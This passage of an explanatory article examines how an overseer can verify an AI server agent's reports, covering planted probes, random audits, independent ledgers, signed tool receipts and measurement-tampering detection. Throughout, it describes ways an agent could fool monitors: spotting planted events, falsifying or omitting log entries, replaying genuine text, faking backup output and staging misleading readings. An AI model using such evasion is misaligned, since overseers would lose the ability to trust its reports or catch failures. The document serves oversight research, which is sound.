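| 98% | 1 | 5% | 2,950 |

Planting more events makes up for the agent recognising some of them, but only up to a point. If it recognised 98%, the engineer would need to plant 590 events a day alongside 1,000 real ones, and that many would probably be easier to recognise.

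An agent that hides a single event gains even more from recognition. With three planted backup failures and one real one a month, an agent that hides one at random has a 75% chance of hiding a planted one. Now suppose it hides whichever failure looks most genuine. If it separates planted failures from real ones as well as Claude Opus 4.6 separated transcripts, the engineer's chance falls to about 24%. With the lowest score in EvalDetectBench it is about 45%. (Both figures assume that the agent's suspicion of planted and of real failures follows normal distributions with the same spread.)

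These figures may overstate how well an agent can recognize a probe that is a small event, such as a full disk, because it offers fewer clues than a whole transcript. But an agent that can investigate may do better than the figures suggest. The models in EvalDetectBench could only read transcripts, whereas the server agent could check which program had filled the disk.

The agent can suspect that some events are planted, as long as planted events look no more suspicious to it than real ones. An agent that suspects both equally often has learned nothing about which are which. Its wrong suspicions even help the engineer, because if it reports every suspicious event honestly, its record becomes more accurate.

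### Making probes from real events

Williams and colleagues came close to this by taking past ChatGPT conversations, removing everything after one of the user's messages, and having the model under test write the next reply. Everything before that reply was genuine, apart from the removal of personal details.

Agents are harder to test this way because their next step usually involves a tool, and the tool's answer depends on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tool's answers. A judge then saw the real and simulated versions of a run's last turn and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had four aids:

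- the original run, so that it could repeat the answers to identical tool calls
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and answers
- read-only access to network services

OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra, and the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the difference may partly reflect Astra's tendencies, but the simulation may also have contained clues.

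The server's engineer has an easier job in one respect, because everything around a planted event on a live server is real. The engineer could take a real request from last year, change the name and the file, and send it again. The agent could still search old logs for a near-copy, so the changes have to be large enough to hide the source without introducing anything odd.

An AI model that writes the planted messages may leave clues in them. In EvalDetectBench, every judge model, whichever company made it, found transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. The difference between model families persisted after the judge model had rewritten the last nine messages. It may therefore be safer for a person to lightly edit real messages, though the engineer would need permission to reuse them. OpenAI used only conversations from people who had agreed to let it improve its models with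 their data.

Planting convincing events also carries a risk, because an agent that learns some customers are fake may treat a real one carelessly. OpenAI lists mistaking a real environment for a toy one as a possible cause of careless behaviour. Anthropic advises Claude, in published principles that cheema quotes, to act as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. It isn't clear how many planted events an agent can see before it starts to doubt the real ones.

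### Sealing the record, then checking at random

The engineer can avoid both recognition and deception by choosing what to check after the agent has finished its record. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample invoices after a company has closed its books. On the server it would work like this:

1. At six each morning, the server sends the night's complete record to the engineer's computer, which stores it where the agent can't change it.
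2. The computer then draws entries at random, giving each a 2% chance. From 1,000 entries it draws about 20.
3. For each of these entries, the engineer or a program finds out what really happened and compares.

The agent cannot tell the probes from ordinary data, because every entry is ordinary when the agent writes it. This remains true even if the engineer tells the agent about the procedure and the 2% rate.

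If each entry has a chance c of being in the draw and m entries are false, the chance of drawing at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − c)^m

| Share of entries checked | 1 false entry | 10 false entries | 100 false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random checks are therefore good at catching widespread falsification but poor at catching a single lie. At the 2% rate, an agent that falsified one entry every night would have a 64% chance of being caught within 50 nights, but an agent that needed to falsify only one entry would usually go undetected.

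The engineer can do better by checking important entries more often. The server runs one backup a night, so the engineer can check that entry every time and keep checking only 2% of routine page requests. This works only for lies that the engineer can anticipate, because an agent that knows the rates can put its one false entry where checks are rare.

### What the random check requires

The agent must not be able to change the record after the draw. Sending the whole record to a computer the agent cannot access ensures this. If the record is too large, the server can send its hash there instead and produce the entries later, but the engineer then has to treat a missing entry as a failed check.

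The agent must also be unable to predict which entries the program will pick. If the program runs on the agent's server, the agent may be able to read the random numbers in advance and falsify only the entries that the program won't pick. The engineer's computer should generate the numbers, after the record has arrived.

The agent can still change the server after the record is sealed, so the draw should stay secret until the check is over. Suppose the record lists every file in the backup, but the backup disk is empty, and the engineer decides to restore file 17. If the agent learns of the choice before the check, it can copy file 17 to the disk and pass. The engineer could prevent this by reading the disk directly or by freezing a copy of it when the record arrives.

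Finally, the engineer needs a way to establish the truth, preferably from a source the agent doesn't control. Restoring a file is a good test of a backup entry. But by morning it may be impossible to verify how much disk space was free at 3:07, and an agent that knows this can put its lies in such entries. The source also has to be accurate. If it wrongly contradicts 1% of genuine entries, 20 checks a night will produce a false alarm on about 18% of nights.

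Random draws from the record can't reveal an omission, because a deleted error message is no longer there to draw. To find omissions, the engineer has to pick random items from a separate list of what happened, such as the storage services' own receipts, and check whether they appear in the record. Where no such list exists, planted events are still useful, because the engineer already knows they happened.

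## What does a second record, kept out of the agent's reach, add?

A second record can show what the agent's own record left out or made up. Hashes and signatures on the agent's record can't do this, because they protect only what somebody chose to write. When Dai and colleagues compared agents' records with a ledger that the harness couldn't edit, they found 64 of 66 alterations, and no invented or changed entries in 84 unaltered records. The comparison works only if the agent can't edit the second record, avoid it or feed it false information.

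### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain reveals later edits only if someone out of the agent's reach has kept a copy of the latest hash.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) automates this for organisations that don't trust each other's computers. The recorder splits the log into batches of, for example, 100 entries. It builds a Merkle tree for each batch by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash is left. It combines that hash with the one for the previous batch and publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain. To check one entry in a batch of 100, an outsider needs seven hashes from the tree instead of the whole log.

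In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. Publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, or about two cents a day for a server that logs 1,000 entries a day. Such a server would publish a hash about every two and a half hours, and an agent that took over the machine could rewrite anything logged since the last hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the recorder can't guarantee that new entries are true after a takeover, and that it isn't designed to ensure that the log is complete.

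The server agent could write a false "backup complete" entry on the night itself, so it wouldn't need to rewrite anything later. A hash chain protects a false entry like any other, as Dai and colleagues' test with aider showed.

### A signed log with three of four emails

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses a hypothetical example to explain why a log can be intact and still incomplete. A firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period, a rule or any records.

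Zhao narrows it to the claim that, before the agent emailed any attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had approved sending that attachment to that recipient. Three separate systems log the evidence: the agent, a server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on such a claim. The claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one violation. It is supported if the records show that they captured every relevant email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

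| What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, with an approval beforehand | This email complied |
| The gateway delivered an email. The agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window, but the approval server's complete log has no approval | The claim about March is contradicted |
| The agent's log names no approval, and the approval server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
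| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth email, because a person might have sent it from the same account. But without the gateway's log, the auditor wouldn't have known the email existed.

Zhao also proves that no seal on the agent's log can make up for the missing gateway. Two different versions of March could produce the same log. In one, the agent sends two emails, both approved. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log's signatures and hashes verify in both versions, so an auditor who reads only the log must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

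The proof assumes an agent that omits things but never logs an action it didn't take. The conclusion still holds if the agent also invents entries, because that makes the log even less informative. The gateway's log can support the claim only if no email can leave the firm by another route.

### Can a careful reader manage without one?

In Dai and colleagues' tests, readers who had only the record often missed that it had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 missed about half of the altered records, and twenty volunteers did worse on the same records. Three volunteers read each copy, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

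Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When asked outright whether a record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 from which aider had left out a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It rejected all 14 records with an invented sentence, which reported a successful test that appeared nowhere else. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

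The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label who had written them. The share of quotations that a model labeled as coming from something other than the agent's own words exceeded the share a mechanical check confirmed by 18 percentage points for Claude, 46 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 55 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An overseer therefore can't rely on a model reader to identify which parts of a record deserve trust.

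### Comparing two accounts of the same run

Dai and colleagues built their second record on the fact that every harness has to do two things. It has to call the model, and it has to act on the computer. Their ledger records both:

1. A program between the harness and the model copies every request and every reply.
2. Another program logs every process that starts and every file that changes.
3. After the run, one check looks for messages in the ledger that are missing from the harness's record. These are omissions.
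4. A second check looks for text in the record that is missing from the ledger. This is either invented or rewritten.

Harnesses also write some harmless text that never reaches the model, such as a closing notice, so the second check needs a short list of exemptions. The basic mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus a small set of rules for each harness's file format.

The runs covered fourteen coding tasks and five harnesses. The tests became progressively more realistic:

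| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writes false entries as it runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New records in five file formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions chosen beforehand, 1 of 115 with some added later |
| Runs by another company's model, with every rule fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The third row is the most reliable because the researchers couldn't adjust the exemptions to suit the records. They also tested whether the rules were too lax to flag anything by comparing each of 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task. The check flagged all 199.

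Even so, with no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The researchers later added two more harnesses under the same rules. There were still no false alarms in the combined 140 records, which lowered the upper limit to about 2%. If agents altered one record in a hundred, a 2% rate would still produce about two false alarms for every real one.

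The zero also applies only to the second check, which looks for invented or rewritten text. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all correctly. All 15 came from SWE-agent, whose records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model had made, mostly because of its bug with several calls in one turn.

One of the two alterations missed in the third row was potentially serious, because it changed a test's output in the record from "FAILED" to "PASSED". That output was the last of the run, so the harness never sent it back to the model, and the copy of the model's traffic didn't contain it.

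Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and told it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being detected. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. Repeating a genuine sentence is a form of replay, with text instead of sensor readings. A one-line change that limits how often the same text can count as genuine caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged a few clean records from one harness.

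### When the harness lies to the model too

A copy of the model's traffic doesn't help if the harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in the record. To check this, the researchers altered a harness so that when a test failed, it told the model the test had passed and wrote the same message in the record. The false message then entered the ledger too.

The process log records each program's exit code, a number returned when the program finishes. A failed test returns a nonzero code. Of the 14 altered runs, 11 had a failed test to disguise, and the exit code contradicted the record in all 11. The same check flagged none of the 14 unaltered runs used for comparison.

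Of these tests, this one comes closest to the spoofing at OpenAI, where agents made a transcript show one command while another ran. A process log outside those agents' reach would probably have shown the real command. But the exit code wouldn't expose the server agent if it replaced the backup program with a script that printed "backup complete" and returned zero. The engineer would have to notice that the list of changed files included no backup, and neither of the two main checks looks for that.

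The ledger also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the computer that stores it. One safeguard is the AI company's own copy of the model's traffic. In the third test, all 708 copies matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the company returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

No run lasted more than seven minutes, whereas agents now work for hours. No agent decided for itself to falsify anything; the researchers made the alterations or told a model to make them. The study therefore measures how well the comparison works when the ledger is out of the agent's reach, but not how hard it would be for a determined agent to reach it.

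### Signed receipts for tool calls

Instead of keeping a full ledger, the engineer could demand a signed receipt for each tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a system called NabaOS that works like this:

1. The model asks for a tool, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few key facts. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
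3. The model receives the output and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and notes which receipt supports each claim.
4. A checking program looks up the receipts, verifies the signatures and compares the claims with the recorded numbers and facts.
5. The user sees the answer with a label showing how well the receipts support it.

If the server agent reported restoring five files and the receipt recorded three, the program would flag the difference. If the agent cited a restore that never ran, the program would find no receipt.

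On 1,800 synthetic examples, the system reportedly caught 91% of false claims and flagged 4% of honest answers, adding 12 milliseconds per answer. The 91% doesn't quite fit the paper's other results, because the paper tested six kinds of false claim in equal numbers and the detection rates for the six average 87%. As printed, the signature leaves out the number of results and the key facts, so someone with access to the stored receipts could change those without invalidating the signature.

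The more basic limitation is that the harness signs the receipts, so they protect a user from a model that misreports its tool results but not from an agent that has taken control of the harness. The system also doesn't cover tools that return wrong data, a stolen signing key, or a misleading paraphrase that contradicts no recorded fact.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) moves the signing to a separate service that the agent can't control. The system is for agents that report to one another, such as when one says the tests passed and another has to decide whether to release the software. The service records each tool call in a log that the agent can't write to, and marks the result as the agent's own word if the agent ran the tool itself, or as independently reported if a separate program ran it. The receiving agent's software then classes each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts a claim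 as proven if it rests only on the sender's word.

Ghosh tested this on 926 messages built from real tool calls, 712 of them false. The system accepted ten of the false ones. In five, a test suite had passed, then failed after the code changed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file it had overwritten. The receipts were genuine but out of date, so this too is a form of replay. Ghosh proposes that the sender include every record since the event, which would reveal the later failure.

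Because of the ten errors, the system missed its target of accepting no lies, one of four targets set in advance. It also narrowly missed the target of proving 99% of honest claims, proving 76 of 78. It met a third target by leaving unproven all 72 claims backed only by the agent's word. An earlier version had accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh fixed the bugs this revealed and retested the system on largely the same messages, so it might do less well against lies that someone else devised.

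Matching an agent's free-text reply to receipts is harder than signing the receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) also signs receipts outside the agent's process, then uses a small language model to find claims in the agent's reply that no receipt supports. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of 34 honest ones. At that rate, an engineer who read three honest nightly reports would typically investigate one of them unnecessarily.

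Ghosh notes that even a valid receipt for a passing test suite proves only that a command finished successfully. A settings file in the agent's folder could have switched off the tests that mattered.

### How a second record fails

The agent may be able to reach the recorder's keys or the machine it runs on. In Dai and colleagues' first runs, the harness inherited the login details for the ledger's database and could have added entries in the other program's name, though none of the five harnesses did. For the later runs, the researchers gave each program its own login and cut off every network route except the one through the recorder. Maxwell warns that if the signing key is in a file on the same machine, the recorder has to run under a separate user account or in a container so that the agent's programs can't read the key.

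The recorder has to run on a different machine from the engineer's server, one where the agent has no login. A separate account on the server wouldn't be enough, because the agent has administrator rights there and can read any user's files. If the agent does get into the recorder's machine, signatures make things worse, because the agent can then produce false receipts that pass every check.

An action may also bypass the recorder. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway on a separate machine that checks and logs tool calls before they run. In tests with two harnesses whose built-in tools were still switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway, though it was available. The gateway's log therefore had no record of the action, even though nothing in the log would have been false. The remedy is to switch off the overlapping tools,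 block other network routes and keep passwords for outside services on the gateway, so that the agent can't use those services without it.

An agent with a command line has many possible routes, and the engineer may not think of them all. It therefore helps to record at a point every route must pass through, such as the server's network connection. An alert on outgoing traffic exposed the Mythos 5 agent on GitHub.

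Finally, the recorder may work correctly but receive a false input. If the agent changes the disk monitor's settings, a recorder on another machine will store and sign the wrong reading. Moving the recorder further away doesn't help, because it has to get its information from a source the agent can't influence. For the backup, that could be the storage service's own count of the bytes it received. Similarly, a protected meter in a power grid is useful only if the connection to the control centre is also protected.

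### Recorders inside protected hardware

If the recorder has to share a machine with the agent, a trusted execution environment can separate them. This is a protected area of a processor whose memory stays encrypted, so even the machine's administrator can't read it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running in that area. The engineer could keep the signing key in the protected area and use the attestation to check remotely that the recorder is the right program.

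Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access can break this protection. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, use a small device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. They exploit the fact that the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same value. In TEE.fail, the attacker looks for repeated values in the encrypted data and infers secrets from the patterns. In Battering RAM, the attacker makes several addresses point to the same place in memory. A full fix requires changes to the processor.

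An agent working over a network can't insert such a device, and data centres are harder to enter than offices, so these attacks mostly matter when the suspect is the operator or a visitor. Software-only attacks are more worrying here. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone with that secret could forge attestations, and an agent with enough control of the machine might in principle carry out this attack.

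Even unbroken hardware vouches only for the program and not for what the program is told.

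## Can an agent pass every probe and still deceive its overseers?

An agent can pass every probe and still deceive its overseers. A secret probe shows that a reading is current and comes from the real system, but the overseer can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. An agent can report the probes honestly and lie about other things, remove traces of its actions, or arrange the scene so that accurate readings mislead. In each case the agent may know the truth, so some researchers try to read that knowledge from its internal activity. This works fairly well in simple tests, but nobody has shown that it is reliable against an agent trying to avoid detection.

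### Live readings and false conclusions

Suppose the ten random numbers that the engineer hid in the customer database all turn up in the next morning's backup. The backup ran, but the agent may also have sent a second copy of the database to an outsider and left that out of its report. Planting a thousand numbers wouldn't reveal the second copy, because the agent has no reason to tamper with any of them.

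The agent can also act and then remove the trace, as in Smith's covert attack. For example, it can add the disk space it has used back to every reading of free disk space.

In staging, the agent leaves the readings alone and changes what they measure. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to set up software with a missing component. In one case the software's tests passed, but only because the agent had created a replacement. The test run was real and current, so it would have passed a nonce check. Telling agents not to replace missing components made this less common but didn't stop it.

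| What the agent does | What the probe shows | What the engineer wrongly concludes | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays the probes and hides a second copy | All ten numbers arrived | The data went only to the backup disk | A network record outside the agent's reach |
| Uses the disk and corrects the readings | Free space responds to every secret file | The disk holds only the company's files | A disk reading the agent can't change |
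| Writes a stand-in for a missing component | The test run is current | The software works | A test of something the stand-in can't do |

Staging is the hardest to rule out, because it can make readings misleading even when the agent never touches them. The usual remedy is to measure the outcome in a way the agent hasn't prepared for. EvilGenie, a benchmark for detecting this kind of cheating, uses hidden tests, monitors the test files and inspects the code.

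### When training rewards looking good

An agent can deceive its overseers without intending to. Companies often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of the model's attempts and the training favours the ones they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only part of what the model did. In its main example, an agent installing software can send any error messages where nobody reads them.

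The same thing could happen with backups. Suppose a backup succeeds half the time. A success is worth 5 points, skipping the backup is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because nobody fixes it. The log is blank after either a hidden failure or a skipped backup. The person rating the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a blank log comes from a hidden failure, so they value a blank log at −1.

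| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the backup with normal logging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Runs the backup and hides any error | 0 | 2 |
| Skips the backup | 0 | −1 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. It would teach normal logging only if the rater thought a blank log was more than 80% likely to hide a failure. A probe of the log would find nothing wrong, since the log is live and every line in it is true.

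Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let J be the true average value of a way of behaving, and J_obs its average value to the rater. The difference between them is

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the results, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Suppose training on the ratings produces behaviour that looks better than the truly best behaviour but is worse. J_obs has then gone up and J has gone down, so the difference has grown. Either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen.

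Lang and colleagues call this kind of rise in E⁺ deceptive inflation. In the backup example, E⁺ rises from 0 to 2. They call the fall in E⁻ overjustification, which means giving up too much to make good work visible. They illustrate it with a student who spends a whole weekly meeting with an adviser reviewing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

The theorem has several assumptions:

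- The same events always produce the same observations.
- Raters favour whichever attempt looks better to them, and make mistakes more often when the two look close.
- The training has unlimited comparisons to learn from, and treats the raters as if they saw everything.
- Observations depend only on the state of the world, which excludes an agent that simply tells people a false result.

The last assumption leaves out much of what the server agent could do. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's money and reports gains that don't exist, but they don't analyse this case. They also note that the problem disappears if raters know exactly how the agent behaves and reason perfectly, a condition they consider unrealistic.

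Training can also account for the raters' limited view. In four small experiments, this led to the best behaviour in three cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to raters whether or not the agent was ready to hide an error, so no number of ratings could show how people would value the two cases separately.

Another remedy is to penalise deception directly. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent alongside a monitor that reads everything the agent did and tries to expose deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation and penalises the agent for those it confirms. They prove that the agent ends up honest if at least one of the best ways to behave is honest, the verifier's errors are small enough, and the expected penalty exceeds the gain from deception.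 In the backup example, with a perfect verifier, a penalty of more than 4 points for each hidden failure would be enough.

In experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the best alternative. But the proof assumes that the monitor sees the agent's true actions. That assumption fails if the agent can spoof its own record, so the method needs a record that is already reliable.

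### When a helpful assistant hides something

Missing information doesn't always mean that an agent has bad intentions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but only the person knows what that outcome is. Each may see things that the other doesn't. An action by the assistant counts as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the person more information.

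In one example, a person wants to install a piece of software and asks for a list of its ten versions. The list shows which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which of those will work with the person's other software, and it has no way to tell the person. The assistant's best move is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version the person picks will work.

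Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons for a perfectly well-meaning assistant to interfere:

| Reason to interfere | What removes it |
|---|---|
| The assistant knows something useful and can't say it | Free and unlimited messages to the person |
| The assistant wants to learn the person's preferences from their choices | Free and unlimited messages in both directions, or a person who chooses so as to reveal those preferences |
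| The person makes more mistakes when given more information | A person who always chooses the best option |

A small calculation illustrates the last reason. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show either a full manual with the exact values or a short summary that identifies only the better setting. The person picks the better setting with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is how much better they expect it to be.

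With the summary, v is always 4, the average of 1 and 7, and the person chooses wrongly 1.8% of the time. With the manual, v is 1 half the time, and the small stakes make the person careless, which raises the overall error rate to 13.5%. The average result is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

So an engineer who finds a shortened log can't conclude from that alone that the server agent is working against the company. But the agent writes a report every morning, so it can usually say what it knows without deleting anything. The engineer can reasonably forbid it to remove log entries and ask it to put the important ones at the top. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time and that people may misunderstand them, so they expect that some incentive to interfere will remain in practice.

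They also prove that a person who knows the assistant's rule for choosing its actions can form accurate probabilities about the world even if the assistant interferes. Someone who knows that the assistant deletes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. This result is of little use to the engineer, who usually oversees an agent because nobody knows what rule it follows.

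### What the other channels can't separate

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives an exact condition for when an agent that controls one source of evidence can get away with a lie. A channel is any source that the overseer reads, such as a log, a disk monitor or a test result. Each channel separates some situations and gives the same reading for others. Suppose the backup should take up 40 gigabytes:

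| What happened | Honest log entry | Fall in free space | Test restore of the whole database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup finished | "Complete" | 40 GB | Works |
| The backup stopped halfway | "No space left" | 20 GB | Fails |
| The agent saved 40 GB of meaningless data | "Wrong data" | 40 GB | Fails |

Suppose the agent controls only the log, and the engineer checks the log against the fall in free disk space. The agent can't pass off the half-finished backup as complete, because free space fell by only 20 gigabytes, but it can still pass off meaningless data that fills as much space as a real backup. If the engineer also does a test restore, the agent can't pass off either one.

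Mahran proves that this is the general rule. In situation s, the agent can make the overseer believe in a different situation s′ exactly when every channel it doesn't control gives the same reading for both and the channel it controls gives different ones. This requires two conditions:

1. The overseer compares the channels and accepts only combinations of readings that some real situation would produce.
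2. The other channels keep giving true readings, whatever the agent does to its own.

The model also has no noise, and it requires the overseer to know what every situation would look like on every channel. A real disk monitor's reading might vary between 39 and 41 gigabytes because customers are using the server. The engineer would have to allow a margin, and the agent could hide small differences within it.

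An agent that controls several channels counts as controlling one large channel. If the server agent controls both the log and the disk monitor, and the engineer has no other channel to check, the agent can hide anything. The same happens in a covert attack.

The rule describes which lies are possible in a given situation, but an agent can also act to change the situation. The server agent could save meaningless data because the disk monitor can't distinguish it from a backup. The engineer therefore has to consider which situations the agent could create that would look like success on every channel it doesn't control. A secret probe can help a channel distinguish tonight's events from a replay of Tuesday's, but not a real backup from 40 gigabytes of meaningless data written tonight.

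Mahran shows that another monitor adds information exactly when it separates two situations that the existing monitors together do not. A second disk monitor would make it harder to falsify the reading, but as long as both readings are true, the engineer would learn nothing new from it, as they do from the test restore. For an outcome that nobody can test directly, such as whether a piece of research is sound, the overseer may run out of outside channels, and examining the inside of the model is then one of the few options left.

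### Eliciting latent knowledge

An agent that saved meaningless data probably represents that fact somewhere in its internal activity, since it had to choose the data and predict how the disk monitor would respond. Getting a model to report such information is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem in a 2021 report, using the thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond.

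The obvious approach is to train the model by rewarding correct answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the two kinds of model this could produce: a "direct translator", which reports what the model itself represents as true, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

People can reward correct answers only where they know the truth. In those cases, both kinds of model give the same answers, so training can't favour one over the other. They differ only when the evidence misleads people, as when a thief has taken the diamond but the camera shows a picture of it. The human simulator would then say the diamond is safe.

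Researchers have some reason to think they can find this knowledge inside a model. According to the same paper, earlier work found that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that simple patterns in their internal activity track whether statements are true. But a pattern that matches the truth in cases people can check may actually be tracking what people would believe.

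### The 2023 benchmarks for measurement tampering

Measurement tampering is a narrower version of the problem, in which an AI system makes several measurements falsely indicate that a desired outcome occurred. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing detectors. Each example pairs a text describing what happened, or what someone plans to do, with several yes-or-no measurements.

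The trusted examples are simple enough that people can be sure nobody tampered with the measurements, so the measurements match the truth. The untrusted examples are more complicated, and the detector never receives ground-truth labels for them. An example whose measurements are all good is a real positive if the outcome is also good, and a fake positive if it isn't.

| Dataset | The outcome | The measurements | A fake positive |
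|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Shine, hardness and the printed contents of the list | The diamond is gone, but a hard rock and altered functions produce the right readings |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI plans a fake website, faked calls and forged records |
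| Text properties | A text meets the last condition in a list | Whether a rewritten text has three features, such as positive emotion | Other conditions on the list add the same features |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The results of several tests | A program meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

The hard rock in the vault is staging because the hardness reading is accurate but describes the wrong object. Altering the function that reports shine is ordinary spoofing. In the stories, GPT-4 determined both what an auditor would find and whether the AI had really made the money.

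The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. Working out whether the diamond is still there should help the model do this well. The researchers then used the model's internal activity to build detectors. Most of these are simple classifiers, which researchers also call probes, but they are unrelated to secret probes.

The main score is again the AUROC, here the chance that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake one. The paper states these scores for the diamond dataset:

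| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tampering | Learns to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness | Learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the theory that the fake ones will look strangest | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Retrains the model to predict whether all measurements are good, but leaves out untrusted examples where they are | 0.89 |

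A fourth method removes the part of the internal activity that encodes "all measurements are good" and trains a classifier on what remains. It also did better than the simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted examples.

The other datasets were harder. Looking for evidence of tampering worked best on the stories and the text properties, but it scored well below a classifier trained on the true answers. On function correctness, none of the new methods beat the baselines. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so these scores reflect what was possible in 2023 rather than what current models could do.

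Even at 0.93, a detector can make many errors. If the scores of real and fake positives follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes also rejects about a third of the real successes. If it is set to reject only 5% of the real successes, it catches about two-thirds of the fakes.

### Why tampering might be easier to detect than other secrets

The researchers' best method relies on failed attempts at tampering. If an agent hacks only one of two cameras, the cameras contradict each other, and a detector can learn from such cases what tampering looks like. Honest work that goes badly tends to produce consistently bad measurements. The accompanying post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, gives this as one reason why tampering may be easier to detect than other things a model knows, though it calls the view "quite speculative".

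*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* similarly compares tampering detection with the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The researchers think tampering detection is more likely to succeed than a fully general solution, but less valuable.

For the server, a contradiction might be a log entry recording a complete backup on a night when free space fell by only 20 gigabytes. A careful agent would leave few such contradictions. To get enough examples, the researchers suggest having people stage partial tampering or training a model to tamper in a safe environment.

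The method also has trouble when someone other than the agent tampers. If a hacker attacks the cameras and the agent fends off the attack, the situation looks like one that could have left evidence of tampering, even though the measurements are favorable and accurate. The detector may then count the agent's defense of the cameras as evidence against the agent.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

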